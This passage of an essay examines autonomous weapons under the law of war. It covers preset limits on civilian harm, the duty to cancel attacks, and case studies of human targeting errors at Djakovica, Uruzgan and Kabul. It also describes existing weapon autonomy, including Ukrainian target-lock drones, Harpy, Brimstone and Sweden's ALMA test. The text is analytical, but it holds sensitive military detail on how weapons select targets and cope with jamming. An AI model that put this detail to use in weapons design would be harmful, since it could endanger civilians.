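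Zając largely agrees with Human Rights Watch about whether software could make the judgement itself. He thinks deciding what is excessive requires an understanding of society and morality that no program short of human-level intelligence has. AI systems have become far more capable since he wrote this in 2023, but greater ability would not remove another difficulty he mentions. Developers can test recognition software against photographs whose correct labels they know, but he doubts that lawyers and ethicists could supply enough proportionality cases with agreed answers. Without such cases, a developer could show that a program's judgements resemble those of certain officers, but not that they are right.

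Both sides of this argument cite the Red Cross commentary. Schmitt and Thurnher take the broad margin of judgement it allows to mean that a rough limit is good enough. Their critics stress that it leaves the judgement to commanders' common sense and good faith, which they take to mean that a person considers the actual case. The passage can support either reading because it was written about human commanders in the 1980s, when there was no need to choose between them.

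A limit also cannot replace the duty to minimise civilian harm, which applies even when the harm would not be excessive. Suppose the limit is two deaths and one cyclist is passing the launcher. If the cyclist will be clear in ten seconds and the launcher is not about to leave or fire, the attacker has to wait. A weapon that only compared its estimate with the limit would attack at once and kill the cyclist unnecessarily. Designers would have to make it search for a less harmful moment, direction or weapon first, and apply the limit last.

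### Numerical limits for people and for machines

Supporters of preset limits can point out that human commanders have used numbers too. Staffs applied the American cut-off values, which were numerical limits on civilian deaths, to many attacks. Defense Daily quotes Sarah Holewinski, the director of Human Rights Watch's Washington office, defending them on the grounds that without such a number nothing forces the military to discuss which civilian casualties are acceptable.

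The cut-off value determined who made the decision, not how much civilian harm was acceptable. An estimate above it sent the decision to a more senior person, while the local commander handled those below it and could still refuse an attack after weighing the harm against the advantage. An autonomous weapon attacks when the estimate is below its limit, without this further judgment.

The difference between a commander and a machine may be smaller in practice than on paper. A commander who knows that thirty civilian deaths are within his authority may start from thirty and treat twenty as moderate, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Under pressure he may not weigh the case at all. If people mostly approve whatever falls below the number, a machine that does the same is no worse in this respect. Zając describes one way it may even be better. A pilot who wants an attack to go ahead may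 lower the estimate to stay within the limit, but software would not do so for that reason.

Even a person who misapplies a limit on civilian harm can notice something it does not cover. Schmitt writes that a drone crew keeps its own legal duties even when a senior officer has approved the attack, and must suspend the attack if unforeseen circumstances would make the harm excessive. The drone crew might see children queuing near the target, or a launcher's crew surrendering. An autonomous weapon reacts to such events only if its designers anticipated them.

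This makes low limits much easier to defend than high ones. A weapon with a limit of zero holds fire whenever it detects a civilian in danger, so nobody has to put a value on a life in advance, whereas a commander who sets a limit of ten has accepted up to ten deaths in a scene that no person has looked at. Low limits are also realistic in some wars. According to Schmitt, American policy in Afghanistan usually ruled out an attack well before the expected harm approached the legal maximum. He adds that in a "hotter" war the legal rule might become the limit in practice.

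### Cancelling or suspending an attack

Even after approving an attack, people must cancel or suspend it if it proves unlawful. Schmitt describes a drone crew watching a man who seems to be burying a bomb by a road. If they realise he is only digging, they must cancel the attack at once. If civilians approach a real target and would leave before it could escape, the crew must suspend the attack until they have gone.

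The launcher beside the bakery may force the crew to choose between these duties and the mission. If the missile is lying flat, they can probably wait for the queue to shorten. If it is upright, it may launch while they wait. They have to decide whether stopping this missile is worth about 20 casualties, which depends on what it carries and where it is going. A preset limit of one or two casualties would forbid the attack and let the launcher fire. The missile might then kill more people than the attack would have, and those people would be outside the view of the weapon's sensors.

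After releasing a weapon, the crew can cancel the attack only if they can still steer the weapon away and the data link works. An autonomous weapon that is out of contact has to cancel the attack itself. The treaty's wording makes this difficult, because the duty to cancel applies when something "becomes apparent", and nothing becomes apparent to a person if nobody is watching. An attacker could not safely use this as an excuse, because the duty to take all feasible precautions still applies to the choice of weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher also say that an attacker must make full use of any sensors that would improve identification.

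Schmitt and Thurnher oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, but they also conclude that the law forbids using one when a human-controlled weapon would cause less civilian harm without reducing the chance of success or seriously endangering its operator. While a drone's data link works and its crew can see the queue, a force would therefore need a good reason to send a weapon that might not detect it. In jammed airspace there may be no human-controlled alternative, and the comparison is then between the autonomous weapon and no attack. Schmitt and Thurnher note that an autonomous weapon could also cause less civilian harm than a human-controlled one, if it has better sensors or can carry a less destructive warhead. In that case, a ban would leave civilians worse off.

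### More time and a higher standard

Unmanned aircraft can also improve human judgement without replacing it. Schmitt thinks it reasonable to expect a drone's operators to accept somewhat more danger to the aircraft if that lets them verify the target better, because no crew is at risk. Zając similarly argues that an expendable autonomous aircraft could come closer than a pilot would dare, or wait for the enemy to shoot first.

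Davit Khachatryan, an expert in international law, develops this point in the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025). He writes about Fury, an autonomous jet from the American arms company Anduril, meant to accompany crewed fighters. Such "wingmen" would fly ahead, draw enemy fire and send back sensor data. A pilot who is not dodging missiles has more time to check for civilians and, if necessary, break off the attack.

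Khachatryan argues that this would also make the law more demanding, because the duty to verify grows with the means available. A pilot with better information would have to check more and would have fewer excuses for a mistake. He calls this an accountability paradox, because the machine that helps the pilot also raises the standard the pilot must meet.

His argument applies to aircraft that support a human decision, and he makes the benefit conditional because operators may trust a wingman's reports too readily and jamming or deception may corrupt them. To meet the duty to cancel, the person in charge must be able to override the machine reliably, even when the enemy interferes with the link. He wants supporters to demonstrate the gains in trials with jamming, decoys and civilian traffic, but he offers no results from such trials himself.

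The higher standard can still apply in law before there is proof that pilots make better decisions. A pilot who could have sent a spare wingman past the bakery but did not would struggle to argue afterwards that nobody could have known about the queue.

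## How well people decide under time pressure

Requiring a person to approve every attack protects civilians only if people judge well enough to catch the mistakes a machine would make. Official inquiries into three attacks on vehicles describe people who misjudged their targets and killed civilians, believing they were attacking an enemy. In the first case, pilots misjudged the vehicles from their cockpits. In the other two, people relied mainly on video from unmanned aircraft.

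### The convoy near Djakovica, 1999

On 14 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, NATO aircraft bombed ethnic Albanian refugees near Djakovica. The timeline below comes from a committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

At about 10:30 an F-16 pilot saw three dark green vehicles of the same shape near a burning house. Fires had been spreading from village to village, and NATO believed Serbian forces were setting houses alight as they moved south. The pilot took the vehicles for troop carriers on their way to the next house. He bombed the first one at about 11:10, passed on the position and left to refuel. A second F-16 arrived at about 11:35 and dropped a bomb 13 minutes later. Meanwhile a third aircraft had found a much larger convoy on a main road. NATO confirmed it as a Yugoslav army convoy at 12:16,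 and the bombs fell at 12:19.

At about 12:40 somebody pointed out that Serbian convoys were not usually that large. People at the scene still thought military vehicles were among the civilian ones, and the first F-16, which had returned, dropped three more bombs between 12:35 and 12:45. The order to stop until someone had verified the target came at about 13:00. Most sources report 70 to 75 deaths.

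The pilots were flying at 15,000 feet or higher to avoid air defences, and most were alone in their aircraft, so they had to fly and identify the target by themselves at several hundred miles an hour. According to NATO, they looked at the vehicles with the naked eye and judged from their size, colour, spacing and speed that they were a military convoy. The same vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video. The video may therefore have been better evidence than the naked-eye view the pilots relied on.

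The committee concluded that nobody had attacked civilians deliberately and that the crews and commanders had not been reckless enough to justify criminal charges. It wrote that the attack stopped as soon as the crews became aware of civilians. This fits poorly with its own timeline, in which about 20 minutes passed between the first recorded doubt and the order to stop. The committee relied almost entirely on public documents and spoke to nobody who had directed or flown the missions. NATO gave only a general answer when the prosecutor's office asked about specific incidents.

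NATO's air commander later told crews not to attack military vehicles mixed with civilian ones, though it is unclear exactly when.

### Three vehicles in Uruzgan, 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team and Afghan troops were waiting to search the village of Khod in Uruzgan, a province of southern Afghanistan. A Predator drone was following three vehicles several kilometres away, which the team took for Taliban reinforcements. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's summary of an inquiry by Major General Timothy McHale, reports that the attack on the vehicles killed up to 23 people and injured 12. A later Los Angeles Times article, *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, reports at least 15 deaths.

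The Predator's crew worked from a base in Nevada. Video analysts in Florida watched the same pictures but could reach the crew only by text chat. The crew spoke by radio to an air controller with the special forces team, whose commander had to decide. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory uses McHale's file to reconstruct how information changed as people passed it along this chain.

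At 5:36 the analysts reported at least one child beside one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. The crew were annoyed and doubted the reports. The pilot told the controller there were "two possible children". At 5:41, after seeing what looked like a scuffle, he reported the possible use of human shields without asking the analysts.

The ground commander then asked for helicopters as a precaution, although nobody had fired on his team. The request passed through several headquarters, and by the time it reached the helicopter crews it had become a report of a battle in progress. One pilot thought a dozen Americans were about to be overrun.

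Shortly before seven, two jets flew over the area, so low that the ground commander thought they had alerted the people in the vehicles. The vehicles turned west, away from Khod. At 7:10 the analysts wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving and were too far away to be outflanking the Americans. The crew replied that it was too soon to tell, and the pilot never passed the analysts' view to the controller.

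By this stage the crew saw almost anything the passengers did as evidence against them. When the passengers stopped to pray, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. When they got out without rifles, the crew assumed they had left the rifles in the vehicles. McHale's team later asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, and he said it could have "travelled north".

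Nobody was in a hurry for most of this time. The ground commander wanted the vehicles to come closer first, and the Predator had been overhead for more than three hours when the helicopters attacked. An officer in charge of such drones had boasted, "Time is not our enemy. We own time." But at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar, the officer on night duty had been in the post for three weeks and saw no reason to wake his superiors. The headquarters' legal adviser didn't arrive until shortly after eight. At 8:20 a colonel higher in the chain of command called to press for a strike.

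McHale credited the ground commander with "tactical patience" but found that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He blamed the command posts for failing to give the commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat, and called the drone crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, 2010). Four officers received reprimands and two junior officers a milder admonishment.

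### A white Corolla in Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation, a bomb at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and well over 100 Afghan civilians. Over the next few days the American military received more than 60 reports of further attacks by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. General Frank McKenzie described what followed in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), the American headquarters for the Middle East and Afghanistan.

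On 29 August as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there and the men in it collected a bag. The drones followed the car for eight hours while men got in and out and loaded containers that the Americans took for explosives. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and a missile hit it at 4:53.

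The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The strike killed him, two other men and seven children. To reduce the danger to civilians, the team had waited until the car was parked and had set the missile to explode inside it. They reported two adults at the scene and thought the area was otherwise clear.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises the findings of the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, who interviewed 22 people directly involved. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to fit new information to what one already believes. Said told reporters that the intelligence itself had probably been sound but had been wrongly connected to that house and that car, according to Air & Space Forces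 Magazine. The handover of a computer bag looked suspicious because the airport bomber had used such a bag. The support teams, like the analysts in the Uruzgan case, could add information only by chat.

Said also found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. According to CBS News, he said the strike team "100% did not pick up on the child".

McKenzie said that this "was not a rushed strike", but later in the same briefing he said his forces had acted under "extreme time pressure". Both statements can be true, because the strike team had eight hours to follow the car but only about two minutes to find out who was in the courtyard. The team also did not have the days needed to learn the driver's normal routine.

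### How much of this was haste

| | Djakovica | Uruzgan | Kabul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 40 minutes for the first vehicle; 3 minutes after confirming the large convoy | More than 3 hours | 8 hours, with 2 minutes after the car parked |
| What people believed | Army and police vehicles | Taliban fighters closing in | A car bomb |
| Evidence against it | Tractors on the cockpit video | Analysts' reports of children and of vehicles leaving | A child on the video |
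| Deaths | 70 to 75 | Up to 23 | 10 |

Lack of time contributed most at Djakovica. In Uruzgan, the extra hours made people more certain of their false impression that an enemy was approaching. A member of the special forces team told McHale that this impression "kept on building, and building, and building".

People can make the same kind of mistake even when they have weeks to decide. Three weeks after Djakovica, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. In mid-April, an intelligence officer had tried to locate a Yugoslav arms procurement office with a method too imprecise for the purpose, and had marked the embassy instead. According to the ICTY committee, the reviewers compared the coordinates only with databases that did not show where the embassy was. Another officer became suspicious and tried to raise the alarm, but did not reach anyone senior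 enough to stop the attack.

A passenger train came onto a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, while a NATO bomb was already in flight. The person guiding the bomb did not recognise the train in the few seconds available. Even a calm, well-informed person might have failed to do so.

More time therefore helps only if somebody uses it to look for evidence against the attack. Said's review recommended giving that job to specific people, described in Military Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) as a "red team" that would sit with the strike team and question its conclusions. This would have been practical in Kabul, where there were eight hours to argue. A crew watching a missile launcher come out of a tunnel may have three minutes. The force could instead argue in advance about what would count as evidence for or against a launcher at that tunnel.

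### Whether a machine would have done better

Software could plausibly have avoided some of these mistakes. A program that searched every frame of the Kabul video for people might have flagged the child. Near Djakovica, software analyzing the cockpit video might have identified the tractors that the pilots mistook for army vehicles. One of the analysts in Florida told McHale that the Predator crew's desire to engage targets got in the way of their assessments, and software has no such desire. If people miss things for these reasons, the standard a machine must meet is lower than it seems.

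Better object recognition would not have prevented the central mistakes in Uruzgan and Kabul. The car in Kabul really was a white Toyota Corolla, as good recognition software would have confirmed, but it was wrongly believed to be the one in the intelligence reports. A weapon instructed to attack any white Corolla leaving that compound would also have killed the wrong people, perhaps at nine in the morning on a public street. In Uruzgan, the error was about the intentions of the people in the vehicles. A machine programmed with the same assumptions would have produced the same result, without the three hours in which somebody might have changed his mind.

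The analysts in the Uruzgan case judged correctly, noticing the children and seeing that the vehicles were leaving. If their messages had reached the ground commander intact, the attack might not have happened. This is an argument for better communication, and perhaps for software that sends every analyst's message to everyone involved. It is a weak argument for removing people, because an aircraft attacking by itself in jammed airspace would have no analysts to notice such things.

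None of this applies directly to missile launchers, where identifying the vehicle goes further towards deciding whether to attack it. A machine that did badly with family cars might still be better than a pilot at telling a launcher from a tanker lorry in an empty desert. Establishing that would require testing both the machine and pilots on launchers and tankers.

### When the software gives the advice

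A force can also leave the decision to a person and give them software that recommends targets. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. It could also worsen confirmation bias, because the person starts with a belief the software supplied.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik argues that automation bias grows as decision time shrinks. Her main real-world example is an American Patriot air defence battery's shooting down of a friendly Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. Viteznik writes that he was nominally in control but in practice only a witness.

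She proposes that American law require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack, except for weapons that stop incoming rockets and shells. She bases the figure mostly on studies of drivers who had to take over from a self-driving car. Drivers who had less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the situation, and having more than about seven seconds brought little improvement.

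Those driving studies are a poor guide to targeting. A driver has to notice a hazard on the road, but somebody approving an attack has to judge whether a distant vehicle is what the software claims. The Kabul team had the parked car in view for about two minutes and still did not notice the child. A five-second wait would at least be a minor delay, even against a moving launcher. Viteznik presents it as a minimum and accepts that it would not have solved the problem in the Patriot case.

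The radar experiment described earlier is closer to the task. Its volunteers usually found the Scud launcher even when the software drew every box in the wrong place, so they did not simply accept the software's advice. They were not in combat, however.

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that individual human approval depends on a working data link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Operators there say there are more attacks than they can properly review. Carey thinks that approving a machine's targets within seconds often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature", and that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none.

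His description of the conditions is plausible, but he gives no error rates, and his conclusion is too strong. A hurried person who rejects half of the software's false alarms still prevents half of the wrong attacks. The check is worse than no check only if it leads people to accept something they would otherwise refuse. For example, designers might allow more false alarms because they expect an operator to catch them. That could well happen, and a trial could measure it by comparing how often the whole system attacks the wrong vehicle with and without the operator.

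Carey would have commanders make the important decisions before launch, when they have time to think. The Kabul strike shows that deciding early also has risks, because the belief that led to the mistake, that a white Corolla would carry the next bomb, came from intelligence received before anyone had seen the car.

### The missing error rate

Three disasters do not show how often people get such decisions wrong, because the number of correct decisions is unknown. Investigators write long reports about attacks that kill families, but hardly anyone writes about a crew that looked at a lorry, had doubts and flew on.

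To compare people with a machine, a force needs to know how many attacks it carried out as well as how many hit the wrong target. Suppose a force knows of ten attacks on the wrong vehicle. Its people were wrong once in 100 attacks if it carried out 1,000 in all, but only once in 1,000 if it carried out 10,000. A machine that was wrong once in 500 attacks would have a fifth of the human error rate in the first case and twice the human error rate in the second.

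The count of mistakes is also unreliable. Central Command acknowledged about six hours after the Kabul strike that civilians might have died, but senior officers kept defending the strike until McKenzie's briefing 19 days later. By then the New York Times had published its own investigation. The strike happened in a capital city in front of the world's press, and a similar mistake on a mountain road could easily have stayed in the records as a successful strike. Even for Kabul, Said's full report is classified. Central Command released 66 redacted pages of its own earlier inquiry only after the newspaper sued, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

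As with recognition software, a fair test would give people and the machine the same cases. Testers would need to count the real targets missed as well as the wrong attacks and the civilians harmed, because a machine that never attacked would have a perfect record on the last two. If people were wrong once in 100 attacks, testers would need to see about 300 attacks by the machine without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that it was wrong less often.

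The choice of people to compare the machine with matters just as much. A machine might easily beat a crew whose warnings arrive by chat and whose senior officers are asleep, but it might not beat the same crew with a red team, a working link to the analysts and a second camera angle. If a force could make those improvements, the test should use the improved crew, because otherwise the machine will look better partly because of faults the force could have corrected without it. Where jamming rules out any crew, the test has to weigh the machine's mistakes against the harm the target would do if it survived.

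The American military may be losing the means to find out whom its people kill by mistake, and without that evidence it cannot show that a machine would kill fewer. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had cut its work on preventing and responding to civilian harm so severely that it could not adequately protect civilians in conflict zones, as The Intercept (2026) reported. On the same day, the commander of the war in Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said that the United States could not corroborate reports of certain strikes.

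## Weapons that finish or choose an attack without a human

Armed forces have long used weapons that complete an attack without human control in its final stage, and they have a few that also choose the target. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (Deptula, 2023) uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which also covers weapons that a supervising operator can override. Its author, David Deptula, is a retired US Air Force general who opposes a ban on such weapons.

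Deptula's examples of autonomy in war range from the Javelin, an anti-tank missile, to the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition. A soldier chooses a tank before firing a Javelin, and the missile only has to follow it. A Harpy crew launches the weapon without knowing where a target is, so the weapon has to select one. Deptula counts only some of his examples as autonomous weapons under the definition.

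| Weapon | What people fix beforehand | What the machine settles | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone with target lock | The particular target | How to reach it if the data link fails | A final flight of seconds |
| Harpy and ALARM | The area and the kinds of radar | Which radar to attack | The radar has to be transmitting |
| Brimstone, using only its radar | The area and the class "armoured vehicle" | Which vehicle to attack | A small search area and a short flight |
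| ALMA test drone | The target types, the ranking rules and the mission limits | Which of several objects to attack | A test range and a pilot on standby |

### Target lock in Ukraine

Drone operators in Ukraine often lose contact with their aircraft shortly before it hits. Russian jamming is the best-known cause, but the attack can also break the link. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, connects to its operator through an onboard Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive or sharp turn can make the antenna lose the satellite. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, reported this in 2026, based on interviews by Business Insider.

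Target lock helps in both situations. The operator finds a target in the drone's video, decides to attack it and marks it. Software on board then tracks the marked object and steers the drone to it, even if the link fails. Ukrainian companies also sell the function as an add-on module. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, these modules are compact chips with software, sometimes with a camera, and they fit drones ranging from small racing-style models to long-range ones.

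People who use and build these drones say humans still choose the targets. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider that every system then on the battlefield had a human in the loop to a significant degree. Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics said many Ukrainian drones could fly by themselves to targets that operators had picked. Bohdan Sas, a co-founder of the Ukrainian company Buntar Aerospace, called the final lock and approach relatively easy to automate. These statements come from one side in the war, and from companies with products to sell, but they agree with each other and claim less autonomy than the companies might want to advertise.

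Michael Carey points out in the Lieber Institute article that the human contribution often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link fails at the start of that stretch, nobody can call off the attack when a bus pulls up or the vehicle's crew climbs out with their hands raised.

Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell fired at a launcher in an empty field lands in the field even if the launcher has left. A drone with target lock follows the launcher. In 18 seconds a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels 200 metres, which may be enough to take it from the field to the bakery queue. By then the operator will normally still be right about the target but may be wrong about its surroundings.

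Designers can instead make a weapon destroy itself when it loses its link. Origin Robotics, a Latvian company that supplies Ukraine, does this with its Blaze interceptor, which finds and follows enemy drones by itself after a person has approved the attack. The company accepts fewer interceptions so that a person can still intervene. That loss is easier to accept for a weapon that works in the air over its own side's territory than for one that has to reach a Russian gun through jamming.

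Another answer to jamming is for the drone to unwind an optical fibre behind it. The enemy cannot jam this link, so the operator can see the target until impact. According to Resilience Media, which covers defence start-ups, the Ukrainian company Huless objects that fibre is expensive and heavy and leaves less room for explosives. Huless has an interest in the comparison because it sells autonomy software as the alternative. Where fibre works, jamming is no reason to leave the last seconds of an attack to a machine.

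### How often the locked drones hit

The most striking published hit rate comes from a manufacturer. Lorenz Meier, the head of Auterion, which makes guidance computers for drones, told The Decoder that drones running Auterion's software hit their targets every time in their first deployments in Ukraine. He said manually controlled drones that lose their link to jamming hit 20 to 40 percent of the time, and that he did not expect Auterion's rate to stay at 100 percent.

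An improvement is easy to believe, because a drone that nobody is steering will usually miss a moving vehicle, but its size is much less certain. If the first deployments consisted of ten attacks and all ten hit, the true hit rate could still be as low as 74 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. The early users may also have saved the new drones for clear targets in good weather. And the 20 to 40 percent figure applies only to manual drones that lost their link, so it should be compared with the figure for locked drones that also lost theirs.

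Even a reliable hit rate would measure only whether the drone reached the object the operator marked. If the operator marks a tractor by mistake and the drone hits it, the attack counts as a hit. Target lock prevents some of the misses caused by jamming, but it does not prevent the kind of mistake that killed civilians in Uruzgan and Kabul.

### One person and several drones

Software can also control the timing of an attack while a person still chooses the target. Prus's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* relays the company's account of a trial at Camp Blanding in Florida on 13 January 2026, in which one operator commanded three drones and authorised their strikes, and the drones then destroyed three separate targets. If all three drones are a minute away and arrive together, the operator has 20 seconds to look at each target, while someone flying one drone has a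 full minute.

*Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that in Ukraine, software from Swarmer, an American-based start-up, lets small groups of drones work out among themselves which attacks first and when. A person still sets the target zone and authorises the use of force. Whether this counts as a human in the loop depends on what the person sees before giving permission. Someone who approves an attack on three identified vehicles has chosen each target, whereas someone who approves an attack on "Russian equipment" in a patch of woodland has authorised a search in which the drones find the targets.

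Ukraine carried out its best-known operation with self-guiding drones, Spider Web, on 1 June 2025. It launched small attack drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and claimed hits on 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target. Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) cites a CSIS assessment that AI tools had probably enabled the drones to spot threats, suggest where to strike each one, and finish the attack if the link failed.

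If those accounts are right, software recognised the aircraft in some attacks. But people had chosen the bases, the route and the type of aircraft weeks ahead, and a bomber parked on a military airfield does not look like anything civilian and will not move in the next few minutes. The operation was more like a cruise missile attack on a well-researched static target than a search for a truck on a road.

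### Harpy and ALARM against radars

Israel has fielded the Harpy since the 1990s. The weapon circles over an area, detects radar transmissions and dives on the source. Its crew can launch it without knowing where the radar is. People decide where to send the Harpy and what kinds of radar it should respond to, and it then attacks a matching radar without further human approval.

ALARM, the British missile that the Ministry of Defence cited in 2011, did a similar job and was launched from fast jets. A radar crew can defeat an ordinary anti-radar missile by switching off the radar before it arrives. If the crew switched off, ALARM could climb and hang from a parachute until the radar came back on. Britain retired the missile in 2013.

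These weapons avoid most of the recognition difficulties described earlier, because they can recognise an air defence radar by its signal. A cheap transmitter that imitates the signal would still work as a decoy.

A radar's signal contains no information about what is beside the radar. Deptula, who commanded the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999, writes that the Iraqis deliberately placed air defence weapons near sites protected by the law of war. He had his aircrews attack some of these weapons with inert bombs, which contain no explosive and do damage by impact. This worked because somebody knew about the protected site and chose a different bomb. A weapon that recognised the radar only by its signal would have attacked it with an ordinary warhead, unless planners had already excluded the area from its search.

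Additional Protocol I is concerned with whether an attacker can direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects. Deptula argues that autonomous weapons are by definition not indiscriminate because they can select targets, but this does not follow, since a weapon can select the wrong lorry. An attacker can probably direct the Harpy at a specific military objective because it homes in on radar signals, but whether its effects can be limited depends on where people send it.

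Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the Harpy, later developed the Harop, a related weapon with a camera that lets an operator watch the target and break off the attack. The company still offers autonomous attack on radars, but the camera makes the Harop useful against targets that do not transmit, and the weapon relies on a person to attack those.

### Brimstone against armoured vehicles

Brimstone is a British missile designed to stop columns of tanks. With the original version, an aircrew could choose a column they had found and fire missiles towards it. Each missile then selected a vehicle in the column, using a small radar in its nose to search for reflections resembling an armoured vehicle. The crew could confine the search to a chosen area, so that the missile flew over friendly troops without attacking them. A missile that found no target would destroy itself.

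This makes Brimstone a more interesting precedent than the Harpy for the forecast in paragraph 311. Its targets can move and do not emit radar signals for it to home on. Brimstone also shows how much a human can decide before launch. A crew that has identified an enemy tank column on an open road has already established whose tanks they are and whether they are still fighting. The legal assessment is the same whether the missile hits the third tank or the fourth. A missile fired into an area where tanks might be, with ambulances and captured vehicles also on the road, would have to pick out the enemy tanks that are still fighting, using the same radar.

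According to an often-repeated account, Britain could not use the original missile in Afghanistan because the rules of engagement required a person to identify each target. In 2008 the ministry had a batch of the missiles modified at short notice so that they could also follow a laser spot, which a crew member or a soldier on the ground could point at a particular vehicle. The missile kept its radar, which helped it hit moving vehicles.

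Britain does not publish its rules of engagement, so outsiders cannot check the missile against them. The account is still credible. The Ministry of Defence recorded in 2011 that crews of the Reaper, Britain's armed drone, followed the same rules of engagement and targeting directive in Afghanistan as crews of manned aircraft. A requirement that a human identify the target would therefore also have applied to jets firing Brimstone, and was not specific to drones.

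But the rules were probably not the only reason. The Taliban used pickups and motorcycles rather than columns of tanks, and a radar looking for armour is designed to ignore such vehicles. If engineers had made the radar accept pickups, it would have accepted civilian ones too, since nothing about the vehicle distinguishes a fighter's pickup from a farmer's. Britain would therefore have needed a way to point at one vehicle even under rules that let the missile choose. With the laser, the decision about whether a vehicle was a fighter's went back to a person, who might have some evidence for it.

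On this reading, the change happened at least as much because the targets changed as because lawyers held the technology back, which is the explanation sometimes given. The radar could do its original job, but the war in Afghanistan did not call for it.

### What was "probably achievable now" in 2011

The ALARM and Brimstone missiles already selected targets without a human approving each one, but people had first limited them to a distinctive class of target in a small area for a short time. Those limits explain how the ministry could concede that a degree of autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" while forecasting independent attacks on mobile targets for 2030.

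The formulas for false alarms show roughly how much this narrowing helps. In the earlier example, software that searched 140 square kilometres for a launcher attacked the wrong vehicle 69 percent of the time. If a crew has seen the launcher and sends the same software into a single square kilometre around it, that chance falls to about 1 percent, because the crew has already done most of the discriminating by choosing where the software searches.

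That advantage disappears on the missions the planners had in mind for unmanned aircraft, which would search for hours over cities and coastlines. The Ministry of Defence expected such a system to become less predictable as the mission and its surroundings became more complex. It thought that whoever was legally responsible for these long missions would have to keep some supervision throughout. Any armed aircraft would then need a two-way data link, although it might not have to be continuous.

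This requirement removes much of the expected benefit of autonomy in jammed airspace. An aircraft that has to report back now and then can keep operating through a gap in communications, but not for hours without them. In 2011, only what the ministry called "niche tasks" remained possible without a link, and the two missiles are good examples.

### The Swedish ALMA test

In January 2026 a drone flying over a test range in Sweden found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes the flight, which was part of ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition), a programme of the Swedish arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors. Scaleout Systems, a company founded by Uppsala University researchers, supplied the software.

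People set the parameters of the drone's mission and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by to take over but did not need to. The drone spent about 200 seconds looking around and completed the mission in under 320 seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. Tom's Hardware and TechRadar both report that the drone did not need outside communications to choose or reach its target, but TechRadar reports that the link to the drone stayed up throughout.

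This was an attack with a human on the loop, because the link was working and a pilot could have stopped it at any moment. The test showed that the software could select a target without help, but not what would happen if it made a mistake while out of contact. Keeping a pilot ready to intervene was a sensible precaution for a first live test.

Unlike Harpy and Brimstone, which look for one class of target, ALMA ranks several. Somebody has to tell the drone whether an engineering vehicle is a more important target than a lorry. According to *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, Scaleout's own summary, the software picks targets based on "mission requirements and real-time environmental data". People therefore write the order of importance, and the drone applies it to whatever it finds.

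Scaleout's ranking of targets by military value resembles Zając's "price tag" for classes of target, but Scaleout mentions no estimate of civilian harm. That doesn't matter on a test range, where there are no civilians. With the launcher beside the bakery, a ranking alone would send the drone to the launcher because it was the most valuable object in view.

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), Scaleout's longer account of its work in Sweden, covers a flight at Karlskoga, where Bofors held its demonstration, at minus 18 degrees and in heavy fog. The target types were a missile launcher vehicle, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. Tom's Hardware treats this as a separate test from the January ALMA strike, and the different list of targets supports that, so the details of this flight should not be assumed to apply to that strike.

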